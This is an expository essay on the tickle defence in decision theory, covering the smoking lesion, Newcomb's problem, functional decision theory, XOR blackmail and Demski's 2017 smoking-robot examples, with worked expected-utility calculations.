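# The tickle defence, the smoking lesion and decision theory for AI agents

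## The smoking lesion and Eells's tickle defence

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act, whereas causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, defends EDT against the smoking lesion, one of the standard examples used against it.

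The smoking lesion example goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. In the 1950s, it had become widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke, as the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but the example takes place in an imaginary world where the companies were right.

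Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a numerical version of the smoking lesion problem in *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. In their version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does no harm, and the agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000, with dollars standing for units of utility.

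| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In either column smoking comes out $1,000 ahead.

### What the two theories recommend

Eells (1985), in *Causal Decision Theory*, described the evidential rule as performing the act that would be the best possible evidence of good outcomes. As a formula, with *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U for utility:

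EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The causal rule changes one term:

CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The expression do(*a*) means setting the act to *a* from outside, as an experimenter would, and then revising only the probabilities of its effects. Everything upstream of the act, including the lesion, keeps the same probability.

To get figures out of the EDT formula one has to say how closely smoking goes with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the act tracks it perfectly, so that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The probability of cancer is then 0.99 given smoking and 0.01 given refraining:

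Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

An EDT agent refrains because she calculates a far higher expected value for refraining than for smoking. A CDT agent smokes, reasoning that she has some fixed chance *q* of escaping cancer whatever she does, so smoking is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and refraining is worth *q* × $1,000,000.

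Most people who accept the stipulations side with the CDT agent. Giving up a harmless pleasure would spare her a piece of evidence about her arteries but do nothing to improve them. In his 1981 paper *Causal decision theory*, the philosopher David Lewis called this an irrational policy of managing the news.

### How the tickle changes the sum

Eells's reply starts from the way the lesion gets anybody to smoke, which is by making them love it. A person who loves smoking can usually tell. Suppose the agent notices a strong craving before she has decided anything. The craving is bad news, and she should raise her probability of cancer there and then. Her choice adds nothing to that. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke and those who abstain have the lesion equally often, so they get cancer equally often too:

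P(cancer | smoke, craving) = P(cancer | refrain, craving)

In such a case, statisticians say the craving screens off the act from the cancer, meaning that once the craving is known, the act gives no further information about the cancer. A "tickle" is any state that the agent can detect by introspection and that screens off the act in this way.

If the craving makes her certain that she has the lesion, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.01 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining $10,000. If the craving leaves her with some lower probability *r* of having the lesion, her chance of escape is 0.99 − 0.98*r* whether or not she smokes, and smoking is still worth $1,000 more. The EDT formula therefore gives her the same answer as the CDT agent's, though the formula itself does not refer to causes.

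The set-up cannot require that everyone with the lesion smokes. If it did, an agent sure she had the lesion would assign refraining a probability of zero, and "the probability of cancer given that I refrain" would be undefined. The comparison therefore requires at least a few people who crave cigarettes but abstain.

Not every hidden cause produces a feeling as obvious as a craving, so Eells argued for a more general version of the tickle, the metatickle, which is a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) lays out the reasoning in steps. Here T stands for the metatickle, C for the hidden cause, A for the act and S for the state the agent cares about, in this case cancer.

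1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so given T the hidden cause makes no difference to what she does: P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
2. Independence runs both ways, so given T the act is no evidence about the hidden cause: P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A).
3. The act was evidence about cancer only by way of the hidden cause, so given T it is no evidence about cancer either: P(S | T, A) = P(S | T).

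The third step needs an assumption about how a common cause relates to its effects. Eells at first assumed that the cause and its effects form a conjunctive fork, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption.

### What the agent has to know

The tickle defence works only if the hidden cause acts entirely through the agent's beliefs and desires, and only if she believes that it does. A lesion might instead change her decision rule, so that she no longer follows EDT. Eells thought the agent could ignore this possibility, because she would expect her training and the rest of her genetic make-up to outweigh any such influence. She must also know her beliefs and desires and take that knowledge into account before she chooses. Discovering a craving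 only by noticing that she is lighting a cigarette doesn't help, because the act is then still her evidence for the craving.

For EDT to recommend smoking, the agent's introspection must remove about 99.9% of the correlation between smoking and cancer. With these payoffs, smoking has the higher EDT value only if it raises the probability of cancer by less than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000; Khan derives the general form of this threshold. Before she introspects, smoking raises the probability by 0.98. Removing 99% of the correlation would leave a difference of 0.0098, nearly ten times the threshold, and she would still refrain from smoking.

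In 1981, Lewis conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he denied that decision theory is only for such agents. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) quotes a passage in which Lewis describes a partly rational agent whose choices respond to something besides her beliefs and desires, or who "cannot quite tell the strengths" of them before she acts. Such a person can still ask what it would be rational to do, and EDT will still give her the wrong answer.

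Eells held that an agent need not start out knowing herself well, because deliberation itself supplies self-knowledge. Sobel (1986) describes the process in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. The agent works out her expected utilities, notices which way she is leaning, treats that as new evidence, and recalculates until nothing changes. But Eells granted that a decision theory ought to be "applicable to less sophisticated agents", which is a good part of what Lewis wanted.

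The other kind of agent is harder for Eells. Suppose the lesion sometimes makes people light up absent-mindedly after they have decided to refrain. Even full knowledge of her desires would not tell the agent whether she is prone to such slips, so smoking would remain evidence of the lesion. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a case like this and the answer Eells and Sober gave to such cases. They hold that a rational agent should take any slips between choice and act to be random with respect to the outcome. If she thinks her act will match the hidden state however she deliberates, standards of rational choice do not apply to her problem, and EDT's bad advice does not count against the theory. Armendt objects that slips can favour one side without coming close to fixing the act in advance. That seems right, because a person who occasionally slips still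 has a decision to make and wants good advice about it.

Huttegger defends Eells on different grounds, arguing that CDT is also demanding because its users must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. On this view, the fair comparison is between the best version of each theory. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it does not help Lewis's partly rational agent.

### Newcomb's problem

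The same reasoning applies to a more famous puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

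Under EDT, taking only box B is worth $990,000 and taking both boxes is worth $11,000, so an EDT agent takes only box B. The figures and payoff table are the same as in the smoking case, with taking both boxes in place of smoking and an empty box in place of cancer. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because the contents no longer depend on anything she does.

According to the metatickle argument, the predictor must have picked up on something about the agent, and if she is rational, her beliefs and desires drive her choice. Once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B. The probability that it is full is then the same whether she takes one box or two, and taking both gets her an extra $1,000. An EDT agent who accepts the tickle defence therefore takes both boxes.

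Eells wanted EDT to give the causal answer without putting causation into the theory, as did the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic form and made a similar argument. People who think two-boxing is correct because the contents of the boxes are already fixed can welcome the result. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds the case of a friend who can see inside box B and would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw there.

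Others think the tickle defence gives up too much. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Many of EDT's supporters consider that record the best reason to hold the theory, and they lose it if they accept an argument for smoking that also favours taking both boxes. Anyone who wants to smoke and also take one box needs a reason to treat a predictor differently from a lesion, and Eells's argument doesn't provide one.

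### Whether deliberation gets there

Much of the later academic work concerns the deliberation that Eells relied on. Skyrms argued in 1982 that it can stall. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises whenever that act has the higher EDT value and falls whenever it has the lower. Her acts stop being evidence about box B only as she becomes certain what she will do. An agent who starts out undecided drifts towards taking one box. As she grows more confident, this evidence weakens until the two acts have equal EDT value and her probabilities stop changing. She is then almost sure of one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

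Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the correlation between act and box keeps shrinking as the agent learns about her own attitudes, whether or not she is close to a decision. She may lean towards one box for a while, but her continuing reflection keeps her from getting stuck at the point of equal value, and she ends up taking both boxes from every starting point. The result holds for agents who act with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that their choices come purely from their credences, utilities and a decision rule they endorse. If an agent believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, the correlation may never disappear, and she may end up taking one box.

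Even complete screening off does not guarantee that EDT agrees with CDT. Smoking and two-boxing are each better in every state of the world, so EDT recommends them once the correlation has gone. Sobel pointed out that other problems lack this feature. In his example, a man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go and buy some only if the advertisement moves him to. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. An EDT agent who deliberates in Eells's way becomes convinced that he is going, and therefore that there is popcorn, before his act stops being evidence. He then decides to go, although he began nearly sure that the popcorn had sold out.

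Khan found a related limit in 2023, using Huttegger's own model. In Death in Damascus, a woman learns that Death, who predicts people's movements very reliably, is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. The problem is unstable because favouring either city gives her reason to think Death will be there. A CDT agent who deliberates and can use a chance device settles on fleeing with probability 0.474, the only option that still looks best once she has chosen it. On what Khan considers a plausible account of how the correlation fades, the EDT agent's choice depends on her initial beliefs. She adds her probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays to her probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she flees. She ends up staying if the sum is above 0.9 and fleeing if it is below. With a predictor who is right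 99% of the time in both cities, the sum is 1, so she stays. Khan could make her match the CDT agent only by having her beliefs shift along a special path at exactly the right speed, and concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories.

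## Yudkowsky and Soares in 2017: the defence works, but the problem should be dropped

Eells was content for the tickle defence to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) counted this against the defence, because he wanted a theory whose followers take one box and still enjoy harmless pleasures. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI.

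Yudkowsky's version of the lesion problem replaces smoking with chewing gum, because cigarettes really do cause cancer. A gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, against which the gum offers slight protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Yudkowsky accepts that the tickle defence lets an EDT agent chew gum. He objects to the metatickle because nothing guarantees that the agent's recalculations will end, and because Eells thought they would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Most decision theorists of the time thought taking both boxes was right, so they counted this in Eells's favour.

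Yudkowsky distinguishes the gum problem from the box problem by imagining that the agent can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor has examined her, even a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put the million in box B. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because doing so would not change her genes.

Benya Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014) raised a different worry, that an AI system would know its own utility function, the formula that assigns a value to each outcome. It would therefore know whether it valued smoking, or whatever goal replaced it, and would choose correctly once it had updated on that fact. This is the tickle defence with easier introspection, and it assumes that the AI has an explicit utility function and can read it. Fallenstein concluded that the smoking lesion was a weak case against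 EDT and offered another, devised with Nate Soares.

An EDT agent plays the stock market. It gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest AI researcher, who can read the agent's source code and is very good at predicting such systems, then does the following:

1. She finds out whether there is a scandal.
2. She predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million on request.
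3. If there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not, she sends an e-mail that explains the whole scheme and requests the money. Otherwise she sends nothing.

If the agent pays after receiving the e-mail, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether the scandal exists. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, retold the story as "Evidential Blackmail", made the predictor perfect, and presented it as a case that Eells's defence does not cover.

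They had a matching story against CDT. This time the researcher has a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it wires her $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because paying is then cheaper. The researcher knows this, so she releases the virus, but she doesn't release it on an agent that would refuse to pay.

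### How an FDT agent handles the lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to avoid both kinds of loss. An FDT agent thinks of her choice as the output of a mathematical function, which takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She chooses as if she were setting that output, together with everything that depends on it:

FDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(my function outputs *a*)) × U(*o*)

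Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and Newcomb's predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and are used to add 6288 to 1048, they both show 7336, though neither affects the other. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so when the agent imagines her function returning "take both boxes", she must also imagine the model returning the same answer and box B being empty. She takes one box because that then has the higher value, as it does under EDT. A lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so her chance of cancer stays the same whichever output she imagines, and she smokes.

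This is the reason, missing from Eells's argument, for treating a predictor differently from a lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares have to define "a love of smoking" to make the lesion case exact, so they give the agent one of two utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she does not. This gives two decision functions, and the lesion determines which one controls her body. She cannot inspect her utility function, so she decides without knowing which one she has.

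Consider an agent who does have the lesion. Let *p* be her probability of having it, and let *q* be her probability that the other function, the one that runs in people without the lesion, would output "smoke". She imagines setting her own function's output each way. Neither setting alters *p*. The chance of escaping cancer is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it, so the values are:

Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

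Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. The factor *p* appears because the function she is setting determines her act only if she has the lesion; otherwise the other function does. An agent without the lesion reasons the same way but values smoking at −$1, so she refrains. In a population of FDT agents, the people with the lesion therefore smoke and the others do not, which is the correlation required for the original story.

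The calculation depends on a graph that shows what varies with the output of the agent's function. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 critique based on a referee report, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work this out. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so to consider an act she will not choose, the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible. By the ordinary rules of mathematics, anything follows from an impossibility, including that box B is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap and call it perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. It matters little in the lesion case, because hardly anyone would draw an arrow from the agent's reasoning to her arteries. If a predictor judged people by a few crude signs, it would be much harder to say whether to draw an arrow from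 the agent's reasoning to the prediction.

### Why they advise dropping the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that recommends smoking, which is the answer they wanted, but they largely reject the problem itself. They agree with Eells that it looks contrived once fully formalised, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires.

Yudkowsky and Soares add their own objection, that the story gives the EDT agent false beliefs. Suppose she lives among other EDT agents who reason as the standard example says they do. None of them smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion in her population. Her belief in the correlation could be true only if her neighbours decided by some other rule, and she would have to be unaware both of that and of her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares say they discuss the dilemma only for its historical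 significance, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it.

Later posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, reach similar conclusions. One writer decided to stop using the smoking lesion to introduce the flaws of EDT, arguing that cancer is correlated with enjoying cigarettes whether or not one smokes them. Another independently made the point about a country full of EDT agents.

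The objection that the correlation would vanish seems weaker than the objection that the problem is contrived. An EDT agent who noticed that none of her neighbours smoked would lose her reason to abstain. If the people with a taste for smoking then started, and the rest did not, the correlation would return. So neither the belief that the correlation holds nor the belief that it has vanished would stay true once everybody acted on it.

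Whether the agent's ignorance is a flaw in the example also depends on how one defines the problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) builds a similar ignorance into Newcomb's problem by stipulating that nothing the participant knows, including any leaning she notices in herself, may change her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right about either choice. By that standard, a participant with an informative tickle faces a different problem. The tickle defence then shows that problems that meet Neal's definition are rarer than they look, but leaves open what EDT should recommend when one occurs.

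### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the lesion with XOR blackmail, a version of the stock-market story with smaller sums. The name comes from the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends the homeowner a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter explains all this. In *termite dilemma*, a short account of the same case, Yudkowsky objects to the name XOR blackmail because people normally mean something else by blackmail. The predictor makes no threat and did not put the termites there.

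Once the letter has arrived, an EDT agent reasons as follows:

Pay: P(termites | letter, pay) = 0, so she loses $1,000

Refuse: P(termites | letter, refuse) = 1, so she loses $1,000,000

She pays. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because in their calculations the probability of termites is the same whether they pay or not.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that perfect self-knowledge would not help her. Even if she knows that she is the sort of person who pays, and is therefore confident that her house is sound, EDT still has her compare paying with the news she would get by refusing, which is certain termites. So she pays the $1,000. Further deliberation doesn't help, because leaning towards paying leaves the comparison unchanged. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, so that "given that I pay" no longer has a meaning. EDT is therefore of little use as a guide to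 choice, because it works only after somebody else has identified the right act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

The cases differ because the lesion influences the choice through a desire, which the agent can look for. Termites have no influence on the homeowner's choice, so she has no tickle to find. Only the letter connects the termites to her choice. Similarly, two coins that land in different rooms are independent, but if an honest friend reports that exactly one came up heads, seeing either coin tells you how the other landed.

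The predictor's perfection also matters, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) shows by turning XOR blackmail back into a lesion case. An honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she does not have it and will not smoke. Refraining would then prove that she does not have the lesion, however well she knows her own cravings, so EDT recommends it.

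Whether the predictor is infallible matters to Eells's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it is, for simplicity, and call it a trivial exercise to substitute a fallible one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and works only from the homeowner's beliefs and desires. By the metatickle argument, a homeowner who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more from her act about the prediction, and so nothing more about termites. She therefore refuses. The tickle defence protects her from this weaker predictor, but only if she also accepts the defence's advice in Newcomb's problem.

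### Can the agent foresee its own payment?

In the comments under Fallenstein's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski applied the tickle defence to the stock-market story. Suppose the agent is going to pay. It can work that out and infer that the researcher foresaw it. Since the agent already knows the prediction, refusing would be no evidence of a scandal, so it would keep its money, which contradicts the supposition. Demski thought this implausible, because an agent that considers refusing will probably consider a world in which the argument for paying fails and the researcher knew that it would fail. In that world there is a scandal. The result therefore depends on how the agent reasons about acts it will never perform.

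Such acts are a general difficulty for an EDT agent that can read its own code. If it can prove that it will pay, refusing has probability zero and the EDT formula does not define a value for refusing. Allowing for a small chance of a hardware fault does not help much, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with another example. An agent may take $1 or $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. She then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 sees taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief remains correct.

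Demski's next comment under Fallenstein's post used a different remedy, known as the chicken rule. If the agent can prove which act it will take, it does something else; otherwise it takes the act with the highest EDT value. A proof that it will pay would make it refuse, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If its reasoning is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, and the EDT formula stays well defined for every act. But the rule also prevents the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires. The agent cannot be certain that it will pay, because for all it knows the rule will make it refuse. It does know that the researcher predicted correctly, so paying is still good news, and it pays. Demski concluded that the chicken rule defeats the tickle defence here.

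### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

The EDT agent does better if she decides before any letter arrives. Let *t* be the probability of termites. A homeowner whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when her house is sound. One whose policy is to refuse gets it only when she has termites. Their expected losses are:

Policy of paying: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000

Policy of refusing: *t* × $1,000,000

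Refusing is better than paying by (1 − *t*) × $1,000. If *t* is 1%, the expected loss is $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. The gap is much larger in the stock-market story, where the 0.4% chance of a scandal costs $600,000 on average, but a policy of paying raises the expected loss to $100.2 million.

The EDT formula itself recommends refusing when the agent applies it to policies at this earlier point. Some defenders of EDT therefore favour an updateless version, in which the agent picks a policy before making any observations and then keeps to it. They take XOR blackmail to be an argument against recalculating after the letter arrives, not against the evidential way of valuing acts. Their critics reply that ordinary EDT still fails, since its followers would want to become a different kind of agent. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Demski observed that an EDT agent with advance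 warning would send the researcher's e-mails straight to its spam folder. Fallenstein agreed, and compared this to a CDT agent that, before meeting Newcomb's predictor, would pay for a potion that made it too weak to lift two boxes.

The updateless reply also affects the track-record argument that many evidentialists use in Newcomb's problem. Among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so payers appear to do far better, but refusers do better among all homeowners. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agents "outperform" others depends on how one measures success, and in particular on whether one counts the problems that an agent's disposition keeps her out of. An evidentialist who wants to take one box and also refuse to pay the predictor has to measure success from before the letter arrives. She can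 easily do this consistently, because in the standard Newcomb problem the agent observes nothing about box B before she chooses.

Even an EDT agent who updates might sometimes refuse to pay. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the homeowner's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the homeowner could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. The simulated homeowner reads the letter whether or not the real house has termites, because the predictor wants to learn how she responds. The letter is then weaker evidence about the house, and if termites are rare enough, keeping her $1,000 may be the better choice by EDT's own standard.

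## Demski's 2017 posts: robots that do not know what they want

Abram Demski tried to repair the smoking lesion in mid-2017, about two months before Yudkowsky and Soares advised philosophers to drop it. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* was the first of three posts (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument). MIRI (2017) listed it in a research update on 16 August. The second post followed on 2 October and the third later that month. Demski first built a case for CDT, then nearly gave up on it, and finally concluded that CDT and EDT rarely disagree for agents who know themselves well.

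Demski at first suspected that updateless EDT could solve every problem that seemed to require causal reasoning, including XOR blackmail. The original smoking lesion did not count against this suspicion, because Demski also thought it was ill-posed for a population of EDT agents. The repaired version had to be a problem that CDT gets right and updateless EDT gets wrong.

The repair starts from the idea that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could take account of every input to its decision. Most agents can't, so EDT treats their acts as evidence about the inputs they missed. CDT cuts the links between an act and its causes, which gives the answer the agent would have reached if it had known those inputs. The argument favours CDT because most agents lack the self-knowledge that Eells used to defend EDT.

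### The smoking robots

Each of Demski's robots has two parts. An epistemic module holds its beliefs about the world, and a decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the decision module. The robot therefore acts on its desires but can only infer what they are from its own acts. This blocks the tickle defence, because the robot cannot notice a craving before it chooses.

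Half the robots love smoking and value it at +10. The others are indifferent to it and value it at −1, because cigarettes cost something. All of them value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys exactly those robots, whether they smoke or not.

| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
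| Indifferent robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Indifferent robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

The robots also use epsilon-exploration, meaning they act at random with a small probability ε. Both acts then have a nonzero probability, so the EDT formula is always defined.

Suppose first that all the robots follow EDT and smoke only when exploring. Smoking is then no evidence of anything, so the smoke-lovers would rather smoke and collect their 10. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked and the others did not, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of destruction, and the smoke-lovers would rather stop. The stable pattern lies between these two. Let the smoke-lovers smoke *k* times as often as the indifferent robots, who smoke only when exploring. A robot that smokes then has probability *k*/(*k* + 1) of being a smoke-lover. Nearly every robot refrains, so refraining leaves that probability at about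 one half. A smoke-lover calculates:

Smoke: 10 − 100 × *k*/(*k* + 1)

Refrain: −100 × 1/2 = −50

The two are equal when *k* is 1.5. If the exploration rate makes indifferent robots smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time.

One commenter derived the general result and checked it with a simulation. If smoke-lovers make up a share *n* of the robots, and *n* is below 0.9, then *k* = 1 + 1/(9*n* − 10*n*²). Above that share, smoking can raise the probability of destruction by less than 0.1, so a robot's expected loss is smaller than the 10 it gains from smoking. In that case, smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/*n*, or about 53% of the time when they are 95% of the population.

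A CDT smoke-lover puts its chance of destruction at one half whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at −40 and refraining at −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys the same robots under either theory, so the EDT smoke-lovers almost always give up 10 and gain nothing by it. The example also avoids the vanishing correlation, because the robots' beliefs about who smokes are true even though every robot follows EDT.

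Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the EDT robots, because they have made no observation that it would help them to ignore. Another commenter proposed that they hand control to a CDT successor that can consult their true utility function. Demski replied that an indifferent robot would see a risk in this because, as far as it knows, its true utility function might favour smoking, in which case the successor would smoke.

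Demski admitted that the robots are badly designed, though not unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, and asked for a more natural example. One commenter offered an agent that must decide whether to attempt a mission with a 50% chance of success. Success adds 100 to its utility and failure subtracts 1,000. The agent can first run a computation that subtracts 10 but moves the chance of success to either 1% or 99%. Running it and attempting the mission only if the chance becomes 99% is worth 34.5 on average, whereas attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The commenter worried that an EDT agent would skip the computation, reasoning that if it finds itself attempting the mission, it must already have computed a 99% chance. Demski answered that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't yet run the computation, and the commenter conceded that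 the example rested on a confusion. A hidden cause of the agent's act is not enough to mislead EDT if the agent knows which stage its own reasoning has reached.

### Treutlein's counterexample

Johannes Treutlein, who works on decision theory, replied in the comments that the same robots could pose a problem for CDT. He kept the two modules and the hunter but changed the payoffs. Smoke-lovers no longer care whether they survive. They enjoy smoking, but it later makes them so ill that it is worthwhile only if the hunter destroys them first. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that he will spare. It is worth −100 to the other robots in either case, and refraining is worth 0 to every robot.

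The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so every smoke-lover ought to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't know that it is one, and cannot use its act as a clue:

CDT value of smoking = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is coming. It therefore refrains. A CDT smoke-lover values smoking at about +10 and smokes.

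Treutlein traced both failures to an inconsistency in the robots' arithmetic. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is an indifferent robot, but scores that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. This is why its acts give "back-handed" information about its desires. To be consistent, it would have to score each possibility with the utility function it would have if that possibility were true. Both kinds of robot would then get the same figures and do the same thing, so their acts would give no information about their desires. In Demski's version smoking would be worth −45.5 to every robot and refraining −50, so they would all smoke. In Treutlein's version they would all refrain. This removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT, but the robots no longer act on their own desires, so Demski's indifferent robots pay for cigarettes they don't want and Treutlein's smoke-lovers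 give up 10.

A defender of CDT retold Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows which kind they are. The sword helps a good person do heroic deeds and gives an evil person a lifelong itch. Someone who thinks that most people are evil should leave the sword alone, as CDT advises, even if she is good without knowing it. A person who can introspect a little might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroism and infer that she is good, but that feeling would be a tickle, and the set-up excludes tickles.

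The sword story, which makes CDT's caution look sensible, leaves out what the robots' decision modules contribute. Each module already uses the robot's true utility function, so a decision to smoke is evidence of what the robot wants. When EDT robots smoke for Treutlein's reason, the smoke-lovers gain 10 each and the others lose nothing. But that reason requires smoking to be evidence of being a smoke-lover. If robots smoked only while exploring, it would not be, and EDT would also value smoking at −40.

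### The football mug

Treutlein's comment almost persuaded Demski to abandon CDT. Demski's second post used a new example, an absent-minded football fan who can never remember which team she supports. She loves owning her own team's merchandise and hates owning anyone else's, and she knows that when she buys on impulse she nearly always picks her own team's. She is looking at a shelf of mugs.

Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth 10 to her and a wrong one −10, and her impulses are right 95% of the time. EDT values buying a mug at 9, because whichever mug she picks is probably the right one. CDT treats her favourite team as a fixed fact that her choice cannot affect, so each mug has a one-in-four chance of being right and a value of −5, and she doesn't buy one. It may seem odd that someone who follows either theory could have such reliable impulses. Demski suggests a fan whose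 calculations add a tiny bonus to her own team's merchandise, just enough to break ties.

EDT goes wrong with the first robots because it treats evidence as influence. CDT avoids that mistake but goes wrong with the mugs because it discards the evidence too. Demski wanted a rule that would keep the evidence, and had already tried one under the first post. That rule compared each act with its alternative, holding fixed what the act had revealed, and chose the act with the larger gain. Treutlein showed that it could still lead his smoke-lovers to refrain.

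The new rule has two steps:

1. Suppose that you have chosen a certain act, and update all your beliefs on that fact.
2. Using the updated beliefs, compare the causal value of every act. The choice is acceptable only if the act you supposed comes out best.

Demski borrowed the idea from game theory, where a mediator may tell each player what to do and the arrangement is stable if everyone who hears the advice wants to follow it. Under this rule the first smoke-lovers smoke, because smoking is 10 better for them whatever they have learned about the hunter. Buying a mug is also acceptable, because once the fan supposes she has chosen a particular mug, it is probably her team's, and swapping it looks like a mistake.

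But buying nothing is also acceptable, because if she supposes she will buy nothing, she learns nothing about any of the mugs. Treutlein's smoke-lovers likewise have two acceptable acts. If they suppose they will smoke, they know the hunter is coming and are glad to smoke. If they suppose they will refrain, they remain unsure whether he is coming, and smoking looks too dangerous. The rule permits the right act in each of these cases but doesn't guarantee it.

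### The tickle defence returns

Demski soon realised that Jeffrey had proposed the same rule decades earlier and called it ratifiability. It requires that an act still look best after you update on having chosen it. Jeffrey had wanted to make EDT behave more like CDT, while Demski had been trying to give CDT some of the strengths of EDT.

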